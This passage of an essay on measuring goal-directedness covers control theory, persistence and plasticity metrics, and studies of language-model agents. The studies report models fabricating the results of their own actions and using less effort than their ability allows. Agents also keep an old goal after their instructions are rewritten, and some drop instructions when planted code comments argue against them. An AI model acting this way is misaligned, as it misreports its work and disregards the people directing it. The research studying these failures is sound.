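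Tugby raises a further worry for purely mechanical explanations of purpose. Representing something that doesn't exist seems to require intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be *about* things, and intentionality may itself involve purpose. This matters less when the aim is only to find out what goal a particular animal or machine has. An observer can use its inner representations as evidence without first explaining how they are possible, but will still need to study its behavior to interpret them.

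### Mistakes

A miscalibrated thermostat has gone wrong, but it is hard to see how a marble in a bowl could go wrong. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that this possibility of error is integral to goal-directedness. Goal-directed actions have to occur when the organism needs them and not at other times, and have to start and stop at the right moment. Their main example is blood clotting. Clots sometimes form when they should not and block an artery, and sometimes fail to form when they should, so that an injury causes life-threatening bleeding.

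Hill and colleagues distinguish being goal-directed from *having a goal*. They count clotting as goal-directed even though nothing in the blood resembles a belief or a desire. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a large protein that injuries reliably expose them to, rather than to the injury itself. Hill and colleagues call this kind of trigger a *marker*. Something that resembles the marker can therefore set off the action by mistake. Markers also help with the problem of missing goal objects, since an action can start whenever its marker is present.

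A homing torpedo makes a similar error in an example from Lee and McShea. The sounds of a passing pod of whales draw it off course, and it turns back toward the ship once the whales have gone, which is some evidence that the ship was the target all along. But if the whales had stayed close and the torpedo had hit one, an observer could have described the result as a mistake or as a success in reaching the source of a sound.

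We therefore need some idea of the goal before we can call something a mistake. Hill and colleagues start from goals that keep an organism alive, such as getting food and fighting infection. This is a reasonable basis for calling a clot in a healthy artery a mistake, but it makes their account resemble Bedau's, in which goals depend on what is good for something. Their account also doesn't provide a test that uses the platelets' behavior alone. Someone who studied only the platelets might conclude that their goal was to form clots wherever they met the marker, and that they did this without mistakes.

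Hill and colleagues also appeal to an inner standard in at least one case. A bird has to finish its nest before it has chicks to raise, so the chicks' survival cannot guide the building. They suggest that the bird works toward an internal standard for the nest, and that its mistakes are variations that fall short of it. That seems plausible, but we would need a way to discover what the standard is.

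### Powers's test for what a system controls

William Powers, an American control engineer, proposed a way to discover such a standard from outside. Like Adams, Powers, in *Living Control Systems*, a 1989 collection of his papers, placed the goal inside the system. He called it a *reference signal*, with which the system continually compares what it senses. But an observer does not have to find this signal. If a system is controlling some quantity, it will act against anything that disturbs that quantity. The test has four steps:

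1. Guess which quantity the system is controlling.
2. Disturb that quantity slightly, and work out from physics how much it would change if the system did nothing.
3. Compare the predicted change with the actual one. If the actual change is much smaller, and the system's own action is the reason, the guess is probably close.
4. Revise the guess and repeat, looking for the quantity that gives the smallest ratio of actual to predicted change.

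Powers described a soldier standing at attention with one arm straight down. If the soldier were not controlling the arm's position, a sideways force of one kilogram would raise it to an angle of about 30 degrees. It moves only one degree, which suggests that he is controlling it.

The marble fails this test if we treat the bowl as part of its surroundings. Our prediction then accounts for the slope, and the marble rolls back as predicted. If we treated the bowl as part of the system, we would have to predict where the marble would go without it, and the marble might pass. The result therefore depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A negative result can also mislead. The heater already at full power cannot make up for the heat lost through an open window, so it fails the test even though its thermostat is set to 30 degrees.

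The test can help distinguish between two goals a driver might have. On a straight, level road in still air, a car stays in the middle of its lane while its steering wheel stays straight, so the driver may be holding either one steady. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crosswind would push the car two meters sideways in two seconds unless she turned the wheel three degrees into the wind. A passenger could also move the car the same distance by tugging the wheel hard enough to turn it three degrees if the driver did not resist.

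| Disturbance | If the driver does nothing | If she is holding the lane position | If she is holding the wheel angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswind | Car moves 2 m, wheel stays at 0° | Car moves 0.1 m, wheel turns about 3° | Car moves 2 m, wheel stays at 0° |
| Tug on the wheel | Car moves 2 m, wheel turns 3° | Car moves 0.1 m, wheel turns 0.15° | Car moves 0.1 m, wheel turns 0.15° |

The crosswind distinguishes between the two hypotheses. If the car moves only 0.1 meters, the ratio for lane position is 0.05, and the driver has turned the wheel to keep the movement that small. Powers remarked that a driver who controlled the steering wheel's position instead of the car's would soon be in the ditch.

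The passenger's tug cannot show whether the driver is controlling the car's position or the angle of the wheel. In still air on a level road, the car drifts only if the wheel turns, so a driver who holds either one steady also holds the other. The ratio of actual to predicted change is 0.05 for both, and repeating the tug would not make the ratios differ. More generally, if every disturbance we try changes two quantities in a fixed proportion, their ratios will always be equal. We can then conclude that the system is controlling something, but not which of the two it is.

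Even the crosswind can't distinguish between some candidate goals. If the lane is 3.6 meters wide, a driver in the middle is 1.8 meters from each line, and a gust that moves her away from one moves her equally far toward the other. She might be following either line or trying to stay halfway between them, and her response to the wind won't show which. Moving the right line out by a meter, so that the lane is 4.6 meters wide, would distinguish the three goals. A driver who follows the left line would stay 1.8 meters from it, one who follows the right line would be 2.8 meters from the left, and one who keeps to the middle would be 2.3 meters from both. In the invoice example, the goals of passing the test and writing a correct program are similarly hard to distinguish if the test catches every error.

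Sometimes a system is controlling both candidates. Powers imagined someone ordering a soldier to point at a passing helicopter. While the helicopter hovers, the soldier's arm stays still and resists a push as before, so the observer cannot tell that anything else is under control. When the helicopter moves, the arm follows it but still resists brief pushes. Powers concluded that one control system keeps the arm pointing at the helicopter by changing the position that a second system maintains. The driver may likewise control the wheel in order to control her lane position. An observer who asks why the soldier holds his arm in that position is looking for a further controlled quantity, such as compliance with the order, and would have to test that guess separately.

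The test can also identify side effects. When a rat presses a lever for food, it closes an electric circuit that delivers the food. Powers argued that if an experimenter left the circuit open and delivered the food some other way, the rat would do nothing to restore the current, which would show that the rat was not controlling it.

Powers held that organisms control what they sense, which adds another pair of candidates for the driver's goal, the car's position as she sees it and its real position. Suppose she sees the road only through a camera, and someone shifts the picture half a meter to one side. She will keep the car in the middle of the lane on the screen, which is half a meter from the real middle. By Powers's test, she is controlling the position she sees. But if she looked out of a side window and noticed where the car really was, she would probably steer back toward the real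 middle and say she had made a mistake.

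## Measuring persistence and plasticity by degree

Powers's ratio measures how firmly a system holds one quantity steady. In 2020 Lee and McShea proposed numerical measures of persistence and plasticity themselves, so that biologists could compare, for example, two species of migrating bird, or the same person when tired and when rested. They meant the measures for systems that people already agree are pursuing something, and they set no score above which a system counts as goal-directed. A high score for a marble in a bowl would therefore not show that the marble has a goal.

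### Moves toward the goal

Lee and McShea treat behavior as a series of moves, each of which either brings the system nearer to its goal or does not. If G of its N moves go toward the goal, G/N is a rough measure of persistence. But something that moves at random will also go toward the goal some of the time. Let R be the share of moves toward the goal that we would expect by chance. Persistence is then

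P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

P is 1 if every move goes toward the goal, and 0 if the share of moves toward the goal is no better than chance. On a line with no boundaries, R is 0.5.

R can be different in other surroundings. Suppose a counter can move only along the lines of a square grid. If the goal is straight ahead, only one of the four possible moves brings the counter nearer, so R is 0.25. If the goal is ahead and off to one side, two of the four do, so R is 0.5. In the corner farthest from the goal, only two moves are possible and both bring the counter nearer, so R is 1 and P is undefined. This seems right, because a counter that can only approach the goal has no chance to show persistence.

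Conditions may also vary from place to place. Lee and McShea imagine a blindfolded person who is looking for a pizza in a large field and can smell it only within 10 meters. A single average over all her moves would not accurately describe her behavior either inside or outside that distance, so they calculate P separately for each region.

An observer can apply this definition without disturbing the system. Lee and McShea reason that a disturbance only changes the system's position, so the observer can check whether the system heads for the goal from any position, however it got there. But a bullet on its way to a target also moves toward it at every moment, so its P is 1, even though a strong gust would carry it off course permanently. To detect persistence in the older sense, an observer has to include runs in which something disturbs the system.

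### The length of the path

To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea record how far from the goal a system starts and how long a path it takes to get there. They find the median path length for each starting distance and fit a straight line to the results. If S is the slope of that line, plasticity is

Q = 1/S

If a system always goes straight to the goal, each extra meter of starting distance adds one meter to its path, so its slope is 1 and its Q is 1. If each extra meter adds four meters, the slope is 4 and Q is 0.25. Lee and McShea measure Q against a perfect run. They could not use chance, as they did for P, because the lengths of random walks vary too much to give a stable slope.

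### Bacteria in a channel and a finger on a metal plate

The first demonstration used recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a narrow channel. A chemical that attracts the bacteria was most concentrated at one end, marked 0, and least at the other, marked 1,022. *E. coli* swims straight for a while, tumbles to face a random direction, and swims straight again. It steers only by making its straight runs longer when the concentration is rising.

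Lee and McShea noted each bacterium's position every half second and counted a move as good if it went up the gradient. In the band from 500 to 600 on the scale, 13,748 of 26,303 moves were good, or about 52.3 percent. With R at 0.5, this gives a P of 0.045. Most other bands also had a P near 0.04. The two end bands had values of about 0 and 0.16, probably because some bacteria were lost from the recordings when they swam out of view.

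To measure plasticity, they chose two lines across the channel, at 300 and 100, and treated each in turn as the goal. The slope was 1.401 for the line at 300 and 1.994 for the line at 100, so Q was 0.714 and 0.502, respectively.

In the second demonstration, one person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The plate had a grid of 17 by 9 points about 2.5 centimeters apart. In each run, the person started at the center and moved one finger from point to point along the grid lines until it reached the source. The experimenters then moved the source and let the plate settle before the next run. In 40 runs, the person first felt the heat from an average of about 3.9 units away.

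At a distance of 3 to 4 units, 85 of 120 moves went toward the source and R was about 0.44, so P was 0.478. At 8 to 9 units, only 19 of 38 moves went toward the source, but R was about 0.45, so P was slightly positive, at 0.088. All other values of P at distances up to 12 units fell between these two. There were too few moves farther out to show much, and the perfect score at 16 to 17 units was based on only two.

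| | Bacteria | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A line across the channel | A hidden heat source |
| P | Near 0.04 in most bands | 0.088 to 0.478 at distances up to 12 units |
| Slope, S | 1.401 and 1.994 | 5.673 |
| Q | 0.714 and 0.502 | 0.176 |

The person did better than chance even where the plate felt no warmer. Lee and McShea explain that the person could see the plate's edges and tended to avoid them and try places not yet covered. They regard this as a bias that their R does not remove. But trying new places is also a sensible way to look for something you can't yet feel, so one could count it as part of the pursuit. What we subtract as chance therefore depends partly on what we have already decided to call goal-directed.

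### Why the numbers do not rank the two

Lee and McShea decline to conclude from the table that people are more persistent and less plastic than bacteria, because the two tasks engaged quite different abilities. They note that a person put into the bacteria's chemical gradient would be worried about drowning, not food. To compare two species, an experimenter would have to find tasks that were alike in the respects that matter to both.

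The person's score also calls for caution, because the starting distance was measured in a straight line but the path was measured in steps along the grid. A heat source three points across and four points up is 5 units away but takes at least 7 steps to reach, so even a perfect searcher would have scored below 1.

Lee and McShea draw two general conclusions. The first is that goal-directedness comes in degrees, since P rose as the person got near enough to feel the heat. This is plausible, but the formula can produce any fraction, so intermediate values were likely anyway. The second is that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, since the bacteria had low P and high Q while the person had high P and low Q.

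The evidence for independence is weaker than it looks because it relies on comparing scores from two very different experiments, which Lee and McShea had just warned against. The bacteria's two scores also come from different samples. P covers every track that lasted at least two seconds, but Q covers only the tracks that reached the chosen line during the recording. Even a bacterium swimming at random would have taken a fairly direct path if it reached the line in time. Lee and McShea acknowledge that short tracks were more likely to be included, but doubt that this distorts the slope.

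On a line with steps of equal length, the two measures would be equal. A system that starts *d* steps away and arrives after N steps must have taken *d* more steps toward the goal than away from it. With R at 0.5, P is *d*/N. If this ratio is the same for every starting distance, Q is also *d*/N. The measures can differ only if steps vary in length or direction, or if the samples are different.

Lee and McShea's thought experiment about two people is a better example. One always has the goal in mind but pursues it in fine zigzags. If her steps are at 80 degrees to the direct route, alternately to the left and right, nearly every step brings her a little closer and P is close to 1. But her path is almost six times the direct distance, so Q is about 0.17. The other person mostly drifts. Suppose he takes 90 steps of one centimeter, half toward the goal and half away, and 10 steps of one meter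 straight toward it. Only 55 of his 100 steps go toward the goal, so P is 0.1, but he covers 10 meters with a path of 10.9 meters. If he does as well from other distances, his Q is about 0.92.

### Efficient paths and alternative paths

Someone who takes one direct route to the goal every time can have a Q of 1. That is far from what Nagel meant by plasticity, which included the use of alternative paths. Q involves different starting distances, but it measures how efficient the paths are, not how many there are.

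Suppose two people walk to work from various points along the same road. Ann knows only the road. Ben also knows three ways across the fields, each three times as long. When the road is open, both walk straight there and have a Q of 1. If floods close the road on most days, Ben crosses the fields on those days, so his median path triples and his Q falls to about 0.33. Ann doesn't get to work on those days, but if we leave out her failures, as Lee and McShea left out the bacteria that never reached the line, her Q is still 1. Ben gets the lower score because he is more plastic in Nagel's sense.

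Lee and McShea acknowledge that their notion differs from Nagel's. They point out that on an unbounded line or flat surface, even a random walk eventually reaches the goal, so being able to reach it from many places would not distinguish directed systems from undirected ones. But a random walk may take a very long time, so with a deadline, Ann's and Ben's success rates would differ. Those rates are closer to what Braithwaite and Nagel had in mind. An observer could close one route after another and count how often Ann and Ben each still arrived.

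*Agent Plasticity* (2026) uses "plasticity" in a third sense, to mean how efficiently an AI agent turns experience into lasting gains on tasks it has not practiced. An agent could be highly plastic in this sense and still know only one way to do each task.

### Forty steps of an invented agent

Suppose a language-model agent takes 40 steps to make a failing test pass, that 30 of them go toward the goal, and that R is 0.5. Then

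P = (30/40 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5

The agent would be halfway between chance and perfect persistence. Forty steps is a small sample, and even if the steps were independent, the margin of error would be about ±0.27. The larger problem is that nobody knows how to obtain the 30 or the 0.5.

To count 30 steps as going toward the goal, we need to measure how far a program that fails a test is from one that passes it. But reading an error message doesn't change the program, so it wouldn't reduce that distance, even though it may be the most useful thing the agent does. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to post a comment on a web page but must first leave the page to log in. The paper suggests estimating the agent's chance of eventual success instead, and counting a step as progress if it raises that chance.

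This makes sense for their purpose, which is to help an agent choose among possible steps. But if we used it as the distance for calculating P, the best possible agent, one certain to succeed, would appear to make no progress, because its chance of success is 1 from the start and no step can raise it. We could avoid this by using the chance that some weaker agent would succeed if it took over after each step, but the score would then depend on which weaker agent we chose.

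The chances of success are also hard to estimate. One way is to restart the agent many times from each step and count how often it succeeds, but some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, may be impossible to undo. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing a model before and after it learned from rewards. It scores a step as progress if the later version is much more likely to take it. In the paper's tests, this score predicted success better than models trained specifically to judge each step. But the score measures progress toward whatever the training rewarded, which may not be the goal an observer has in mind.

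R is no easier to find. A bacterium in a channel can only move up or down the gradient, but an agent can write any command. If "chance" means typing random characters, almost no step would help and R is near 0. If it means choosing at random among sensible commands, R might be 0.7, and the same 30 good steps out of 40 would give a P of only 0.17. Some researchers avoid these difficulties by building small artificial worlds where they can define a random baseline or work out the best moves, which most of the work people give to agents doesn't allow. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) has models stack blocks, with random stacking as the baseline. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses grids on which the best moves can be calculated.

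Even with a distance and a baseline, we would already have to know where the goal is, as Lee and McShea say. Their bacteria example shows why P can't identify it. For a bacterium that is still beyond both lines, every move toward the line at 300 is also a move toward the line at 100, so its P is the same for both.

Lee and McShea also assume that a system's tendencies stay the same throughout a run. An agent whose repair has just been refused can use its record of the refusal, and may behave differently for the rest of the run. We often want to detect such a change, but P would average over it.

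A simpler approach is to rate persistence on a scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests, includes a scale whose lowest level is abandoning a task immediately and whose next level is continuing for two or three steps. This approach doesn't require a distance or a baseline. But if only length of effort counted, an agent that submitted the same rejected repair fifty times would rate highly.

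### Predicting behavior from a supposed goal

Instead of counting moves toward a goal, we can ask how well the goal predicts what a system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take this approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It has four steps:

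1. Suppose that the system has a certain utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a value.
2. Work out how a system with that utility function would behave at each level of success it could achieve. Where several ways of behaving are equally successful, assume the most random one, which has the highest *entropy*.
3. Find the level that best predicts the system's actual behavior.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats every action as equally likely.

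The accuracy of a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the system took. A perfect prediction scores 0, and worse ones score below 0.

In the paper's example, a mouse is in the middle of a row of squares. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. It goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse likes cheese gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its accuracy is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A prediction that gives each move a probability of 0.5 has an accuracy of ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The MEG is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always goes toward the cheese, its MEG is 0.69.

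We can calculate P for the same mouse, since it has only two moves and R is 0.5.

| How often the mouse goes toward the cheese | P | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0% | −1 | 0.69 |

MEG and P give different results for a mouse that avoids cheese. Its behavior is as predictable from the cheese as that of a mouse that seeks it, so both mice have the same MEG, though MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign. Lee and McShea designed P for goals that attract, and they attribute negative values to chance.

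Both measures depend on varying the conditions. Suppose a mouse always turns right. If the cheese is always on the right, the mouse's P is 1 and its MEG is 0.69, as if it were pursuing the cheese. If the cheese is on the left half the time, both scores fall to 0.

MEG requires a value for each outcome, but not a distance to the goal. We also don't have to know the goal beforehand, because we can try every utility function in some large class and keep the one that best predicts the agent's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues did this for a simulated agent crossing a small grid beside a cliff, with a wind that sometimes blew it toward the edge. They rewarded it for reaching any square in a goal region, and made the region one, two, three or four squares long. The agent behaved as well as possible in each case. Its MEG for the goal it had been given was 37.8 with one square and 18.9 with four,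 since a larger region is easier to reach by accident. But when they searched for the best utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. With four squares, the agent always headed for the nearest ones, so the narrower goal of reaching those squares predicted its path better than the goal it had been given.

The search therefore finds a goal that fits the behavior but may not be the agent's true goal. To tell the two apart, someone would have to block the nearest squares and see whether the agent went to the others. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments of this kind, like those Kenton and colleagues proposed, might separate true goals from ones that merely predict the behavior well.

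MEG also depends on which outcomes we consider. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation has the highest possible MEG with respect to its own actions, because we can invent a utility function that values exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would reveal little. We could instead consider the state of the program's files, or whether the test passes. But if the actions are still strings of text, the baseline is again random typing, and an agent that finished the task would get much of its score just for writing commands that work. Calculating MEG also requires being able to try out different ways of behaving in the same environment, and they warn that the calculation may be too large to carry out for complicated environments.

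Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. One of their cases is a mouse searching a grid that contains no cheese. No move is better than any other for getting cheese, so the mouse's MEG is 0 however hard it searches. This is Scheffler's problem of the missing goal again. MacDermott and colleagues reasonably answer that MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, and a lack of evidence does not show that there is no goal. We could find some evidence by putting the mouse in a grid with cheese.

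Their point about how finely we describe goals is harder to answer. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within an hour, and a mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese. No measure can include every such distinction. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. This seems right, but much about the score is still objective. Two observers who agree on the possible goals, the available actions and the situations to test will get the same number for the same mouse. If one of them thinks the mouse wants only cheddar, they can add cheddar and brie to the list of possible goals, put one on each side and run the test again.

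## How steadily language-model agents pursue the goals they are given

An experimenter who gives an agent a written goal does not have to guess the goal from the agent's behavior, and can change the surroundings to see whether the agent still reaches the goal. The agent's behavior may tend toward a different goal, but the written one is a sensible first hypothesis. If the rules forbid no route, any route to the goal counts as a success.

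### Routes through a grid

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter language model from 2025. They gave it a text map of a square grid showing its position, a goal square and the walls, and it chose one move at a time from up, down, left and right. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from fully open to mazes without loops. The model made ten attempts on each of 300 grids. An attempt ended in failure if the model had not reached the goal after one and a half times as many moves as the shortest route required.

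A move counted as accurate if it began a shortest route from the model's current position, so moves after a mistake could still be accurate. Accuracy was 97.3 percent in the smallest grids and 78.7 percent in the largest. It fell from 100 percent in open grids to 66.6 percent in mazes. Part of the fall in mazes has little to do with the model, because a maze usually has fewer correct moves at each step and the accuracy score, unlike Lee and McShea's P, does not correct for moves that are right by chance.

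The researchers then rotated the grids, reflected them, exchanged rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes alters the difficulty of the task, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. This is some evidence of plasticity, because the model reached the goal from different starting points and by different paths. It is weaker evidence that the model has no preferred direction. If the original grids had goals on every side, a preference for moving right would help the model on some of the changed grids and hurt it on others, and the effects could cancel out. The test provides little evidence about persistence, because nothing interfered with the model during a run.

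In another grid, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 runs.

When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. The key drew 75 percent of the model's non-optimal moves, but only about 3 percent of all moves were non-optimal, and the model reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs. The key had a clearer effect in a grid with two equally short routes, where the model collected a useless key from one of them in 67.3 percent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Marking the same square with a meaningless symbol could test this.

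### Wrong moves on a wrong map

Arghal and colleagues argue that behavior alone cannot show how goal-directed an agent is. A model may pursue its assigned goal but move the wrong way because it has a mistaken picture of the grid. A model with some other goal may also behave well when doing so serves that goal.

To look for a representation of the grid inside the model, the researchers trained *probes*, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity. The best probe identified up to 75.7 percent of squares correctly. On average it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but it often missed walls. The researchers then compared the model's moves with the map decoded by the probe. An average of 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on this map.

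This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal, but the evidence is limited. Some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance, and overall the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one. Altering the internal activity in a single layer did not change the model's moves, and the researchers could change them only by altering all the layers at once, so the probes may have decoded information that the model was not using. The model's behavior is also some evidence against a different goal, because a model that makes almost every move correctly in small grids probably has the same goal in large ones, where it makes more mistakes.

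GPT-OSS-20B was far behind the strongest models by late 2026. Arghal and colleagues also tried GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model from late 2025, on grids where fog hid each square until the model came near it. The model retraced its steps unnecessarily and walked toward dead ends it had already seen. The trial was informal and unscored, but it suggests that the difficulty was not confined to small models.

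### Ability and effort

A model that builds a poor tower out of blocks may be unable to build a better one, or may be using only part of its ability. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, chosen from a set of three to five. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 percent, so a good estimate requires several. The researchers test how well the model can measure by having it estimate the height of a single block in a separate subtask. They then simulate 10,000 towers by a builder whose errors are as large as the model's and who always uses the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height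 of these towers is the height the model would reach on average if it fully used its abilities.

In a hypothetical example, random choices give an average tower height of 15 centimeters, full use of the model's abilities would give 18, and the model's actual towers average 17. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measured less accurately and could average at most 17 centimeters would score 1 for the same towers.

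Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still much worse than the ones it could have built.

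The method works only if the subtask reveals the model's full ability. If a model also holds back when it has only one block to measure, its score will be too high. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model that stops early may be balancing two goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

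This score measures neither persistence nor plasticity directly, even when the task includes perturbations. In one task, models had to build two towers of similar height while the researchers replaced 20 percent of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly, although no model did the task perfectly. But because the score compares each model with its own ability, a model that is bad at repairing a tower can still score 1 if it is equally bad at building when that is its only task.

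A simpler experiment bears directly on persistence. The researchers asked each model to stack 15 blocks, made the tower collapse at a certain height, and watched whether the model rebuilt it. Except for the Gemini models, models with higher goal-directedness scores were also more likely to rebuild the tower. Rebuilding required little plasticity, since a model could stack the blocks the same way again.

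Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025, on models that were old by late 2026. They left out models trained to reason at length before acting, because these often made up the results of their own actions. No one seems to have published a retest on newer models.

### Pressure to change goals

During a long task, an agent may gradually stop pursuing its original goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated investment firm. The agent's standing instructions were either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. Each stock was either profitable and polluting or clean and less profitable, so the agent could not serve both goals with the same money. An agent instructed to cut emissions might receive emails from pension funds that needed higher returns, or news of competitors doing better,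 but none of these messages included an order to change its goal.

The researchers measured drift by comparing the agent's investments under this pressure with those it made without it. An agent that put 80 percent of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure but only 60 percent under pressure would have a drift score of 0.2. They tested four 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With plainly worded instructions, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift was much lower when the instructions called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other.

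An agent could do perfectly well in the experiment by ignoring every email. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent keeps the same goal, but not whether it can adjust its behavior to reach that goal, which persistence also requires.

A second experiment comes closer to testing persistence. The agent first had to make money as a means to its main goal of cutting emissions, then switch to that goal once the firm had enough. By then it held mostly polluting stocks, and it would miss the goal unless it sold them. Most of the agents drifted more after a longer first phase, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs. But after 64 rounds, with added pressure from emails and news to pursue profit, it kept many of the polluting stocks, scoring 0.72 on a separate measure of failing to sell.

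Arike and colleagues think that the agents were partly repeating patterns in the record of their earlier actions. Drift was mostly much lower when the researchers replaced that record with filler text of the same length, so length alone does not explain it. When they erased the record but left the stocks in place, drift no longer increased with the length of the first phase. When they filled the record with meaningless replies, agents drifted more as the number of replies grew, though most of the correlations with the original results were not significant. If this explanation is right, repetition can also make an agent look steady. An agent that buys clean stocks in the first round may keep buying them because it has done so before, and an observer can distinguish this from pursuing the goal only when the situation calls for something new.

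Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future leading models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed almost no drift under the original pressure. They made the test harder by having each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, with the record of that agent's trades in view. Several models continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently across the trading experiments. After the longest goal-switching runs, most of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks.

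Unclear instructions caused some of this drift. GPT-5-mini drifted less when explicitly told that its budget included the stocks it already held. The setting also mattered. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest first, most agents recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

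An agent can also keep a goal for too long. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the standing instructions halfway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. An observer who had seen only the original instructions would have judged them steady. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested whether models would leave a goal when a better one was available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to keep its goal there, switching in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each.

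Drift also depends on the competing goal. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a standing instruction and added code comments with arguments against it. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were more likely to abandon an instruction that conflicted with privacy or security than one that protected them. An agent that seems to lose direction may therefore be pursuing a goal it acquired in training.

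### Obstacles in the middle of a task

The most direct test of persistence is to put something in the agent's way while it is working. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) did this in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* with models that were writing short programs. When a model was about to write a line of code, the researchers wrote the beginning of the line for it. The beginning was sometimes helpful, sometimes odd but harmless, and sometimes misleading in a way the model could still recover from. For example, if the task was to count the words that begin with a vowel, a misleading beginning might count all the words. The model could still succeed by subtracting the words that do not begin with a vowel.

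| Model | Helpful start | Harmless oddity | Misleading start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 97% | 63% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94% | 57% | 12% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 94% | 57% | 21% |

The percentages show how often each model completed the line so that it worked. They indicate very little persistence, but the conditions were severe. The models could not erase the bad start or reason in writing before they continued. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B often did the right thing on the next line, which the test did not count. A language-model agent can normally run the program, see that it is wrong and rewrite it. These were also fairly small open models, well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

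The same models did better on plasticity. Sen Sharma and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that represented the next job in the program. When they copied this pattern from a run in one programming language into a run in another, the model usually did the first run's job in the second run's language, using different code. The success rate reached 96 percent when they copied the pattern from the point just before the job began. This shows that the internal pattern can affect what the model does, which the probes in the grid experiment did not show.

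Agents that use tools face more ordinary obstacles, such as a search service that stops responding. *AgentPerturb* (2026) describes tests that change an agent's instructions, tools or other surroundings but keep the original goal unchanged and achievable. These changes consistently lowered performance. The researchers examined 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, succeeded without the change but failed with it. The model rarely questioned the altered information and often carried errors forward without checking them. These failures do not show that it had lost its goal, because an agent cannot compensate for a change it does not detect.

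Even when a failure is obvious, an agent has to choose between retrying and finding another route. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a test in which agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2 percent of trials. Repeating a call may be sensible if the tool is temporarily busy, but not if it no longer exists, so neither always retrying nor always switching works in every case. *When Tools Fail* (2026) varies both task complexity and the kind of failure, which can show when an agent is no longer able to find another route.

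## What agents do when the expected route is blocked

When an agent gets round a refused repair or a broken tool, it does roughly what Romeo does at the wall. This suggests an argument:

1. A system that reaches a fixed end by varied means, despite perturbations, is purposive.
2. Language-model agents do this when something blocks the expected route.
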